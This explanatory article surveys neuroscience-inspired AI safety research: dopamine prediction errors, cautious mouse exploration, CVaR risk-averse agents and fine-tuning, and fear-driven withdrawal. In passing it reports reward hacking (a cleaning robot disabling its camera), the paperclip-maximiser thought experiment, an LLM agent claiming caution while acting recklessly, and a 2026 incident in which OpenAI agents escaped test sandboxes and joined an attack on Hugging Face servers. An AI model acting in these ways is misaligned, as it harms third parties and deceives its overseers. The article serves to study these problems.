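# Neuroscience as a guide to AI alignment: brain mechanisms for safe exploration, novelty and cooperation

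## The argument for taking brains as a guide to safe AI

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend, without harmful aims of its own. It is part of AI safety, which covers all ways of reducing harm from AI. Most alignment research starts with the AI systems themselves. A smaller group of neuroscientists and safety researchers starts with brains, because animals and people can do things that engineers struggle to get from artificial systems. They usually survive exploring the world, they cope with new situations, and they often care what happens to others. The group proposes to find the brain mechanisms behind these abilities and build versions of them into AI.

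AI has long borrowed ideas from the study of brains. In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault gives examples including reinforcement learning and convolutional networks, which imitate the processing stages of the visual system. These ideas made AI more capable, and much of NeuroAI, the field where neuroscience and AI meet, still aims at capability. For example, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research plan from a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, aims to make AI less clumsy in the physical world, less brittle in its learning and less wasteful of energy and data. Borrowing from brains to make AI safer is newer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, November 2024) is the fullest statement of this approach, a roadmap of more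 than a hundred pages for neuroscientists curious about AI safety and for people who fund the field.

### Reward, prediction error and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Reward is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is for the learner, and the reward function is the rule that assigns that number. An engineer writes the reward function for a game-playing program, for example by assigning a set number of points to a win. In an animal, the genome specifies at least part of the reward function, since a hungry animal doesn't have to learn to find food rewarding.

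Much of the alignment problem lies in the gap between the reward function and what its author wanted. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, repeats a standard example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its sensors register no mess may learn to switch off its camera. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, measured this gap in small simulated environments. They gave the learner a reward function but scored its behaviour with a second function that it never saw, so a learner that collected plenty of reward could still score badly.

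Whatever the reward function, a learner needs some way to turn past rewards into expectations. The standard way uses the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Write $V$ for the expected reward, $r$ for the reward that arrives, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the expectation. The update is

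$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Let $\alpha = 0.2$, and suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. The animal expects nothing at first, so $V = 0$. The first drop produces an error of 1 and raises the expectation to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8 and raises it to 0.36, and the third produces an error of 0.64 and raises it to 0.488. After twenty drops the expectation is about 0.99, and the animal learns almost nothing from further juice. If the light then comes on but no juice follows, the error is about −0.99 and the expectation drops to about 0.79.

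That is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, from the psychology of animal learning. Temporal-difference learning, the version common in machine learning, computes an error at every moment instead of once per trial:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

Here $V_{\text{next}}$ is the reward the learner expects from the situation it has just entered, $V_{\text{now}}$ is what it expected a moment before, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. When the light comes on without warning, the trained animal in the example goes from expecting nothing to expecting nearly a full drop of juice, so the error now occurs at the light, and there is hardly any when the juice arrives.

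Dopamine neurons in the midbrain show this same pattern. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes the classic result, published in 1997 by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, who recorded from these neurons in macaque monkeys. Firing rose when juice came unexpectedly. Once a visual signal reliably preceded the juice, the neurons responded to the signal instead of the juice, and firing dipped when the experimenters withheld expected juice. According to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017), a rhesus macaque has fewer than 200,000 of these neurons, which have a baseline rate of 0.3 to 8 impulses a second and fire in brief bursts at 20 to 30.

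Such a correlation could be a by-product of learning. To test whether the signal causes learning, experimenters made a macaque's dopamine neurons sensitive to light and activated them with light after some reward-predicting pictures but not others. Alikaya and colleagues report that the monkey came to choose the pictures followed by stimulation, although the juice reward was the same for both. So the signal does drive learning about value in the rest of the brain.

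Individual dopamine neurons fit this pattern less closely than their average does. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so bad surprises register over a narrower range than good ones, according to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that 13 of 44 rat neurons changed their firing significantly after an unexpected reward, but only 7 did when an expected reward was missing. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* describes some rat dopamine neurons that do the reverse, firing more when an expected reward fails to arrive. These exceptions don't overturn the main finding, which is still about the best known match between a brain signal and a term in a learning algorithm.

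All such learning draws on situations the learner has already met. Distribution shift occurs when a system meets situations that differ from those in its training. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that encounters a child running into the street, in a snowstorm, at a broken traffic light. More training data helps, but the number of such combinations grows exponentially and no dataset covers them all. The roadmap argues that people do better partly because they represent features like colour and shape separately and can recombine them, so someone who has never seen a pink elephant recognises one at once.

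This term is distinct from novelty and safe exploration. Novelty is how unfamiliar a stimulus or situation is to the learner, whether or not it is useful to know about. Safe exploration means trying unknown actions or places while avoiding irreversible harm. This is difficult for a trial-and-error learner because some errors would destroy it before it could learn from them.

### The four premises

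The roadmap's authors do not number their premises, but their argument needs four:

1. Humans explore safely, cope with novelty and cooperate.
2. These abilities come from the brain's architecture and its learning algorithms.
3. Researchers can find the useful mechanisms and separate them from the harmful ones.
4. The mechanisms would work the same way in a machine.

The roadmap's clearest example of the intended benefit is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes the whole world apart, people included, for raw material. Mineault and colleagues ask what would happen if the AI's rewards came from the human reward system. A prosocial agent, one that tends to help others or avoid harming them, would have a motive not to cause mass suffering. An agent built for safe exploration would avoid drastic, irreversible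 change even if it had misunderstood its task. An agent with homeostatic rewards (rewards for bringing some internal quantity closer to its target, which stop once it gets there) would gain less and less from each further paperclip.

These agents are safe largely because they are described that way. The thought experiment shows why someone would want such drives in a machine, but not whether anyone can write "avoid drastic change" as a reward function that a clever optimiser won't find a way around. The argument relies on its last two premises to show that this can be done.

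The roadmap is slightly inconsistent on the second premise. In its abstract, the good properties are "a function of the architecture of the brain" and its learning algorithms, but in the more careful introduction, human capacities for cooperation emerge only "in part" from neural architecture. The rest presumably comes from upbringing and society, and the size of that share matters a lot.

The methods proposed for the third premise are still at an early stage. The roadmap assesses eight proposals, from simulating whole brains in biophysical detail to inferring the brain's reward functions, and describes many of them as embryonic. One of the main obstacles it lists is that reward functions are hard to infer uniquely from brain data.

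Dopamine is the natural precedent for the fourth premise, since it shows that one learning rule can run in both neurons and software. But the rule came mostly from psychology and computer science rather than from studies of the brain, and physiologists later recognised it in the firing of dopamine neurons.

Kiefer rejects the fourth premise on philosophical grounds, arguing that motivation in living things depends on the physics of the body. An organism's random internal fluctuations help to drive its behavior, under constraints that act as rewards. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations so that its code runs reliably. Copying the brain's cost functions (rules that score outcomes, like reward functions with the sign reversed) into a digital machine therefore supplies "precisely half the story". On this view, such a machine would not really value anything, and Kiefer expects it to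 keep hacking its rewards.

How much this weakens the safety case depends on what "value" has to mean. Anthony Zador, who co-wrote the roadmap, restated the case for learning from brains in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), using deliberately minimal definitions of "know" and "care". A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. Zador's example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of the separate environments of a cybersecurity test and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went back to work when another urged it on. In Zador's terms, it knew the attack was harmful but did not care. That definition of caring does not rule out digital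 machines, so the safety case can hold even if Kiefer's metaphysics is right. It would fail if Kiefer's prediction about behaviour came true, and experiments can test that prediction.

### What would count as safer

"Safety" covers too much to test directly, so Mineault and colleagues divide it using a scheme from DeepMind, the predecessor of Google DeepMind. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini set out the scheme in September 2018 in the first post on the company's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

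Robustness means that a system responds safely to inputs its makers did not expect. It includes safe exploration, coping with distribution shift, and representing uncertainty well enough to detect gaps in the system's knowledge. In The Transmitter, Mineault illustrates a failure of robustness with a photograph of a pet chihuahua. An image classifier labels the photograph correctly, but when targeted noise that a person cannot see is added, it confidently labels the dog a microwave.

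Specification means giving the system the right goal, so that it does what people mean and not just what they wrote. The cleaning robot with its camera off is a failure of specification. It may be perfectly robust and still pursue the wrong goal competently in any house.

Assurance, or oversight, means being able to check that a system works as intended, either by examining its internals or by monitoring its behavior in use. A brain mechanism could make this checking easier without improving the system's behavior, for instance by giving overseers a readable alarm signal.

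A mechanism that serves one of these goals may not help with the others, and may even hurt them. For example, making a system more robust is no gain if the system has a bad goal. The roadmap also considers a related worry, that brain-inspired methods will simply make AI more powerful, and favors approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability.

### How closely to copy

Researchers must also choose how much of the brain to copy. They usually describe the options using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem the brain is solving, the algorithmic level describes the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes how cells and synapses carry out the procedure. For dopamine, the problem is to predict reward so as to get more of it, the procedure is the prediction-error update,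 and the implementation is a small population of midbrain neurons whose bursts and pauses change the amount of dopamine reaching other brain areas.

Mineault and colleagues sort their proposals by these levels. Inferring the brain's reward functions is a computational-level project, in which the engineer takes the goal from the brain and lets the machine find its own way of meeting it. Models that learn to predict how visual neurons respond to images are at the algorithmic level, and detailed simulations of a whole brain are at the implementation level. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) argues for adding brain-like structure to today's large models, namely actions, parts that combine into wholes, and a memory for particular episodes, in the hope of making them safer and easier to interpret.

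The levels carry different risks. A full simulation would preserve whatever makes brains safe, even if nobody knew what that was, but it is probably many years away and would be computationally very inefficient. Copying a goal or an algorithm takes less computation and is possible now, but it relies on having kept the part that matters. The roadmap warns that a strong bet on the upper levels "may miss crucial details". It recommends working at all of the levels together, though most attempts to build something have had to choose among them.

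### Whether humans are safe

Mineault and colleagues concede, in a passage on whether humans are safe, that people fight wars, favour their own family, political side and race, and are easily manipulated. This is to their credit, because the argument's first premise looks weak given the historical record.

Baldi and Segerie, of the University of California, Irvine and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, go further, arguing that natural intelligence is not safe and that our species has survived it only by building up layers of defence. The innermost layer is a genetic capacity for empathy and aversion to harming others. The next layers are parents' example and discipline, explicit principles such as the Ten Commandments, law, people's constant watching of one another, and finally police, prisons and armies as a last resort. They find a counterpart in AI for each layer, from architectures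 with a built-in leaning towards empathy, through training on human feedback, to confinement and kill switches.

If that is right, much of the apparent safety of human brains depends on families and states. An engineer who copied the innate drives perfectly would reproduce only the first layer. Baldi and Segerie still see some value in this layer, and evolution's partial success gives them some hope that artificial systems can reach at least a similar level. But they also list reasons why the outer layers may not carry over to AI. Raising an aligned person takes about two decades, while producing a leading AI model takes roughly one year. Children acquire their abilities and values together, whereas developers train a model first and align it afterwards. People also cannot make exact copies of themselves that pool what they learn, which presumably makes them much easier to police.

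Mineault and colleagues reply in their roadmap that researchers should copy particular human properties, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation, rather than a whole person. They doubt that even an exemplary person such as Gandhi would be a good template, and identical twins lead very different lives, so a faithful replica might still turn out badly. If researchers could read off human reward functions, they could keep the relevant ones and discard those behind aggression and power-seeking. Mineault and colleagues add that the right values for an AI may differ from human ones, since two parties competing for the same niche tend to come into conflict.

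This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend on the third premise rather than the first. Selective copying works only if the good parts can be separated from the bad, and it is far from obvious that they can be in social behaviour. The roadmap lists loyalty to one's own group as a human fault and cooperation as a virtue, but the same circuits may well produce both. Perception looks easier to separate, because the mechanisms that let a person recognise a dog through visual noise probably have little to do with war.

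The reply does have one clear advantage because it needs a weaker first premise. The argument no longer has to assume that humans are safe, only that some brain does better than current AI in some particular respect. For example, a mouse's caution around a strange object may be worth copying even if neither mice nor humans are safe overall.

### Two subsystems and four questions

Proposals about drives often rely on a hypothesis by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch within a lifetime, mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes estimates that it makes up roughly 96% of the brain. The steering subsystem consists of the mostly hardwired parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It supplies reflexes and innate drives, and it sends the learning subsystem the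 rewards it learns from. An innate drive, such as hunger or the wish for company, is a part of the brain's reward function that the genome specifies. There is evidence both for and against this division.

Byrnes wants to work out the innate drives beneath human social and moral intuitions, edit them, and install them in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full breadth of human ability. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, attributes human intelligence to a learning algorithm centred on the cortex that differs from language models and is more powerful. The plan is meant for a machine of this kind rather than a language model. A drive that worked in such a machine might have no obvious place in the systems companies now sell.

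So transfer, meaning building a brain mechanism into an artificial system so that it has the same useful effect there, can fail at several points. We can find where it failed by asking four questions: What did researchers find in brains? What algorithm, if any, did anyone derive from that finding? Did anyone build the algorithm into an artificial system? How did it affect the system's safety, as distinct from its performance?

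Dopamine does well on the first three because the recordings are solid, the algorithm is explicit, and engineers use it routinely. It offers nothing by itself on the fourth. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes how each good surprise raises the prediction, so the next equally good surprise requires a better reward, and the animal keeps seeking more. A machine with the same rule and a reward function for paperclips would keep seeking more paperclips.

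## How mice approach unfamiliar objects

Some dopamine neurons have little to do with reward. One group sends its axons to the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part of a deep brain structure that helps select actions. Dopamine there rises in response to new or intense stimuli and seems to drive learning about what to avoid, so it is a candidate mechanism for safe exploration. The most detailed evidence comes from mice encountering a harmless object for the first time.

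### From caution to boldness

*Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues, 2022) reports how 26 mice responded to an unfamiliar object in an open arena, after two days of getting used to the arena without it. Software tracked each animal's nose, ears and tail base on video. In the first ten minutes every mouse approached the object nose first, with its tail behind it, and then retreated. Akiti and colleagues call this risk assessment.

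After that, some mice began to expose their tails to the object as they explored it, while others never did. These differences were stable. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated with its time there on the second day (0.87) and the fourth (0.66). The first-day time did not correlate significantly with how long the mouse had spent in the same spot before the object was introduced, so the differences were due to the object rather than a preference for that part of the arena.

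An object can be unexpected without being unfamiliar. To separate the two, Akiti and colleagues familiarized nine mice with an object beforehand and compared them with nine that had never encountered it. Both groups first approached with their tails behind them, but the mice that knew the object quickly switched to the bolder approach. Surprise alone seems to be enough to prompt a brief inspection, and unfamiliarity also holds back the bolder approach that follows.

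The dopamine neurons matter mostly for this second effect. Akiti and colleagues used a toxin to destroy the neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum in 17 mice, and gave 17 others a sham operation. All the mice still began cautiously, but those without the neurons later made more tail-exposed approaches and spent more time near the object. In a finer analysis of their movements, they also made fewer cautious approaches and retreats, so the loss probably weakened the early caution a little.

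Recordings from 15 mice are consistent with this account. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse was closest to the object and about to retreat. Mice with larger dopamine responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails.

### A second kind of prediction error

An earlier experiment suggests that the signal reinforces avoidance rather than triggering it. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018) reports that mice without these neurons still avoided novel or intense stimuli at first but did not keep avoiding them.

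In experiments described in Watabe-Uchida and Uchida's *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, thirsty mice chose between a left and a right port for water. When a mouse drank on one of the sides, the experimenters used light to activate dopamine axons in its brain. Mice came to favour that side if the axons were in the ventral striatum, where dopamine follows the usual reward prediction error, but came to avoid it if the axons were in the tail of the striatum. Mice without the dopamine neurons that project to the tail no longer learned to avoid a side that delivered puffs of air, but they still learned to avoid bitter water or a smaller drink. The brain therefore seems to have at least two kinds of dopamine learning, one for reward and one for external threats.

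Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, found that a new cue strongly excited dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum from the start, whereas axons in the ventral striatum responded only after the cue had been paired with reward.

Akiti and colleagues put this into a model that uses temporal-difference learning, with threat in place of reward. It works like this:

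1. The object gets a default threat level before the mouse has learned anything about it. This probably depends on physical salience, such as how large or loud the object is.
2. On reaching the object, the mouse registers more threat than it predicted a moment earlier. This error raises the threat it predicts on its way there next time.
3. Nothing bad happens, so the threat attached to the object falls towards zero, and the threat predicted on the way there eventually follows.

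The threat predicted near the object therefore rises before it falls. If it passes a threshold, the mouse stops approaching, never finds out that the object is harmless, and stays afraid of it. Akiti and colleagues suggest that brains have such a default because death and serious injury prevent learning. They also report that a different model, in which the signal predicts salience and promotes inspection until it becomes too strong, produces a similar range of behaviour.

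Later work has mostly supported the link to avoidance. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025), thirsty mice had to fetch water past a "monster", a moving object that charged noisily when they crossed an invisible line but never hurt them. Dopamine in the tail promoted avoidance even when this meant the mice got less water, and mice with larger dopamine responses avoided the monster more (a correlation of 0.69 across 19 animals). *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* links changes in how hungry mice explore new objects to weaker dopamine signals in the tail.

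*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports a result that doesn't fit this account. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail strengthened whatever action the mouse had just taken in a given situation, and had no detectable aversive effect even at higher power. The same mice did show the usual dopamine responses to threats, so perhaps the region contains two populations of neurons, one for threat and one for movement. Because of this conflicting result, the evidence from removing the neurons is firmer than the evidence from stimulating them.

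### Weighing the worst outcomes

In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan offer a different explanation for the behavior of the same 26 mice. Their simulated mouse plans ahead and gives extra weight to the worst possible outcomes.

They use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the agent more cautious. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst outcome.

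Suppose that approaching an object pays +1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, and that staying away pays 0. The mean is $0.95 - 0.50 = 0.45$, so an animal that goes by the mean approaches. Now take the worst 20% of outcomes. They consist of the 5% that are disasters and another 15% that go well:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.2} = \frac{0.05 \times (-10) + 0.15 \times 1}{0.20} = -1.75$$

An animal that decides by this number stays away. If experience lowers the probability of disaster to 1%, the worst 20% of outcomes includes that 1% and 19% that are successes. The average becomes $(-0.10 + 0.19)/0.20 = 0.45$, so the animal approaches.

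The amount of experience a mouse needs depends on the strength of its initial belief as much as on the content. Shen and Dayan represent beliefs about danger as something like a tally of attacks and safe visits. A mouse that starts as if it had already seen 1 attack in 20 visits puts the danger at 5%. Its CVaR turns positive just after the 35th safe visit, and its estimate of the danger falls to 1 in 100 after 80. A mouse that starts as if it had seen 10 attacks in 200 visits also puts the danger at 5%, but it needs 350 safe visits for its CVaR to reach the same point.

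An animal that stays away from an object gets no safe visits to learn from, so learning in the model needs a way to start. The simulated mouse can approach cautiously, which yields less information about the object but gives it a better chance of escaping a predator, or confidently, which yields more information at greater risk. It also believes that the chance of detection grows the longer it stays and resets when it returns to its "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object. Each visit without an attack lowers the estimated danger and makes longer visits worthwhile.

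A bonus for exploring draws the mouse out of its nest, since novelty can be rewarding as well as alarming. The bonus shrinks while the mouse is at the object and slowly recovers at the nest. If it runs low before the mouse has learned that the object is safe, visits become rare and short, and the mouse learns very little from them. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring, and in their model it explains the behavior of the most timid animals.

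### How well the model fits

Shen and Dayan sorted the mice into 12 brave, 5 intermediate and 9 timid animals. Brave mice became confident in their approaches and later visited less. Intermediate mice also became confident but kept up their visits, and timid mice never became confident. With parameters fitted to each animal, the model reproduced most of this, including when each mouse changed its behaviour and how long and how often it visited. However, the model can't produce the gradual shortening of visits seen in some mice, and it had trouble reproducing sudden jumps in visit length.

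The model describes the mice's behaviour well, but this fit is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The model has nine adjustable parameters for each animal and has to match only a summary of that animal's behaviour, averaged over a few phases. Shen and Dayan also did not test the model against recordings of neurons.

The bigger problem is that the fit doesn't require CVaR. Shen and Dayan found that a version of the model that uses the mean instead fits equally well, as long as each mouse has its own initial beliefs about danger. A version that used CVaR but gave every mouse the same initial beliefs could not reproduce the range of behaviour.

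The worked example shows why a cautious mouse and a pessimistic one are so hard to tell apart by their behavior. The cautious mouse averages only the worst 20% of outcomes, which has the same effect as multiplying the probability of disaster by five. A pessimistic mouse that averages all outcomes but believes the danger is 25% also values an approach at $0.75 - 2.50 = -1.75$.

The two explanations would predict different behavior if the danger were real and lasting. If the true risk were 5%, a mouse that started out pessimistic but kept gathering evidence would eventually learn this and approach, while a mouse that judged by the worst 20% of outcomes would stay away for good. The object in Akiti's experiment was harmless, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two. For now, the mice's behavior is evidence that prior beliefs about danger matter, but it provides little evidence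 about whether brains compute anything like CVaR.

### Risk-averse artificial agents

The study of behaviour took CVaR from engineering, where it was in use before anyone applied it to these mice. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning to limit the worst long-run losses, takes its basic formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2000 work on optimisation. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), which used CVaR to model how people plan, keeps the terminology of finance and machine learning.

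Its main recent use in AI safety is in language models. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on human feedback by training a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusting the first to score well on average. A model can score well on average and still give a few terrible answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the average with CVaR to reduce toxic output in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J.

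Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, went a step further and trained one model whose caution users can set when they run it. They write CVaR in a form that suits gradual training:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\right\}$$

Here $Z$ is the score of an answer, $\eta$ is a threshold the system learns, and $(\eta - Z)_+$ is the amount by which the score falls below the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. In the mouse example the best threshold is 1, and the formula gives $1 - 5 \times (0.05 \times 11) = -1.75$, as before.

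In a test for harmful answers, where higher scores mean less harm, the worst 20% of answers from the small model Pythia-70M scored −2.83 before fine-tuning. The earlier risk-averse method raised this to 5.57 when trained on the worst 90% of answers and to 8.48 when trained on the worst 10%. Liu's adjustable model scored 8.54, although it had never trained at the 20% setting.

Caution sometimes involved a trade-off. When the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the score for the worst 20% of answers from 0.29 to 0.66. But it lowered the score for the worst 80%, a measure closer to the overall average, from 0.89 to 0.79. The standard deviations between training runs were around 0.25, so the exact size of the trade-off is uncertain.

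These are real gains on a safety measure, but the main results come from a model with only 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on models with up to 8 billion. Other learned models did most of the scoring, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes reward hacking possible.

None of this visibly draws on the mouse experiments, though the mouse model and Liu's method both cite a 2015 paper on CVaR by Chow and colleagues.

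In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) had eight thirsty mice cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and punished them with puffs of air. They then trained artificial agents in a simulation of the same arena. The mice and the standard agent had similar success rates, at 86% and about 80%, but behaved very differently. The mice paused near the entrance in about 28% of runs, while the standard agent never did. An agent run by ChatGPT-4 was also reckless, although it wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal".

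Han and colleagues made two changes to the standard agent. They multiplied the penalty for bad experiences by 200 when the agent replayed them in training, and they altered the value that it learns to predict:

$$r + \gamma\left(Q(s', a') - k\,\text{Var}_a\,Q(s', a)\right)$$

$Q$ is the reward the agent expects from an action in a given situation, $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the action the agent would choose there, and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. The variance is large when some actions look much better than others, which happens when the predator is close. The new agent paused in about 32% of runs. The places it visited overlapped 86% with those the mice visited, up from 21%.

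This shows that a simple penalty can produce mouse-like hesitation. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the overlap and the pauses measure how closely the agent resembles a mouse, and an agent could look careful without being captured less often. The penalty is also not CVaR, and Han and colleagues cite neither Akiti nor Menegas. None of this work tests the algorithm closest to the tail-of-striatum findings, in which the agent starts with a default level of threat and corrects it through experience.

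### Where the caution comes from

CVaR makes an agent cautious only about dangers it already considers possible. In the worked example, an agent that assigns zero probability to disaster walks straight up to the object. It values the approach at +1 for any $\alpha$, because every outcome it considers possible is good.

Han's mice avoided the robot after a single puff of air, while the artificial agents typically needed several. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to millions of years of evolution. The agents' slower learning is tolerable in a simulation, where they can be caught a thousand times. A language model can likewise produce its worst answers during fine-tuning, where they hurt nobody and a model that scores harm identifies the bad ones. In both cases the designer has supplied the knowledge of danger, as a penalty or a scoring model. An agent exploring the real world for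 the first time would need that knowledge before it made a mistake.

The mouse's default response to an unfamiliar object seems to depend on physical salience, which is quick to compute and a reasonable guide when large, loud things are often dangerous. It isn't obvious what default to give an AI agent that works with software, where there is no comparable cue. A command that deletes a company's records may look much like one that deletes a temporary file.

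A designer would also have to decide how easily experience can overturn the default. A few lucky escapes will erase a default that changes too easily, but an agent whose default changes too slowly will end up like the nine timid mice, which never approached a harmless object with confidence. Shen and Dayan's model predicts that even these mice would eventually have done so, but the experiment was too short to test this.

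## Fear as a brake on risky actions

Some fear is innate and guards against dangers that killed many of an animal's ancestors. A mouse, for example, is wary of a new object before anything has hurt it. Animals also learn to fear dangers they have met and survived. In the standard laboratory procedure, a rat hears a tone and then gets a mild electric shock, and after a few pairings it freezes at the tone alone. Both kinds of fear limit exploration, because a frightened animal freezes, retreats or stays away.

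### The amygdala and learned threat

Learned fear depends heavily on the amygdala, a small cluster of neurons deep in each temporal lobe. Signals about the tone and the shock converge there, and its outputs reach the brainstem areas that produce freezing and flight. The amygdala is also involved in innate fear. SIAT's *Researchers Uncover Neural Circuit Mechanism behind Individual Differences in Innate Fear* describes two responses to threat, sustained escape and rapid habituation, and traces them to separate routes into the amygdala.

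The best-known human evidence comes from a woman known as S.M., who lost her amygdala on both sides to a rare genetic disease. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues showed her coloured slides and followed one colour with a blast from a boat horn. Most people soon start to sweat slightly when they see that colour. S.M. did not, although she could say which colour came before the horn. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop. She had told them that she hated snakes, but she held one and kept asking to touch larger ones, even though she knew they were more dangerous.

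Fear can also arise without the amygdala, however. Feinstein and colleagues later found that S.M. and two other patients with similar damage panicked when they breathed air rich in carbon dioxide. Neuroscience News' *Beyond Fear* describes evidence that the amygdala also helps the brain switch between learning about objects and learning about movements when it is unclear which is the better guide.

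### A reflex mixed with choice

Psychologists distinguish two ways a predicted harm can change behaviour. In instrumental learning, an animal learns what each action leads to and chooses accordingly. In Pavlovian learning, it learns to predict what will follow a situation, and the prediction triggers a built-in response. When the animal predicts harm, it often withdraws, whether or not withdrawing helps.

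*Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* tested how learned predictions of gain or loss affect people's actions. Participants learned which pictured mushrooms to collect or throw away, and in a separate stage learned that other stimuli predicted gains or losses. When these stimuli were combined with the mushroom choices, those that predicted losses promoted withdrawal and inhibited approach, even though they were unrelated to which mushrooms were good.

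Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, turned this reflex into an algorithm for safe exploration. Their agent scores each action $a$ in situation $s$ as follows:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega\,V_p(s)\,\mathbb{1}[a \in A_p]$$

$Q$ is the learned value of the action, counting both rewards and punishments. $V_p$ is the pain the agent predicts in that situation, written as a positive number. The last factor is 1 for withdrawal actions and 0 for all others, so predicted pain makes withdrawing more appealing. The weight $\omega$ runs from 0, where the reflex has no influence, to 1, where it has complete control.

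Suppose approaching is worth 0.6, withdrawing is worth 0.1 and the predicted pain is 0.5. With $\omega = 0.2$, approaching scores 0.48 and withdrawing scores $0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18$, so the agent will probably approach. With $\omega = 0.6$, approaching scores 0.24 and withdrawing scores $0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34$, so the agent will probably withdraw, even though it knows the same things in both cases.

The weight depends on uncertainty, which the agent estimates from the average size of its recent prediction errors:

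$$\Omega \leftarrow (1-\alpha_\Omega\,\alpha)\,\Omega + \alpha_\Omega\,\alpha\,|\delta|, \qquad \omega = \min(\kappa\,\Omega,\ 1)$$

Here $\delta$ is the prediction error, $\alpha$ and $\alpha_\Omega$ set how fast the average moves, and $\kappa$ converts the average into a weight. An agent that is often surprised therefore withdraws more readily and becomes bolder as its predictions improve. Earlier studies had linked this kind of average to amygdala activity during fear learning.

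The rule does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones. With the settings from the first simulation ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\alpha_\Omega = 0.6$, $\kappa = 6.5$), finding the goal for the first time produces an error of 1, which raises $\omega$ from 0 to 0.39. A first step onto a painful square produces an error of only 0.1, which raises $\omega$ from 0 to 0.039. Discovering a large reward therefore strengthens the reflex more than a minor injury does.

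### What caution saved and what it cost

The first simulation used a grid in which the goal was worth 1 and each painful square carried a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten went in an unintended direction. Mahajan and colleagues measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 attempts and efficiency by the total number of steps. As they raised a fixed $\omega$ to 0.5, the agent accumulated less pain but took more steps. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because it kept avoiding pain and rarely found the goal that would have ended the attempt. The agent with the flexible weight was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

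A second simulation showed that the reflex can reduce reward. A T-shaped maze had a goal worth 0.1 on the left and one worth 1 on the right, behind squares that inflicted at least 0.5 of pain in total. After discounting for delay, the right-hand goal was slightly better, and an agent without the reflex chose the two about equally often. Agents with a strong fixed reflex chose the small reward on the left. Mahajan and colleagues see this as a useful property, since later gains can't cancel the memory of pain, but in this maze it led agents to the slightly worse goal.

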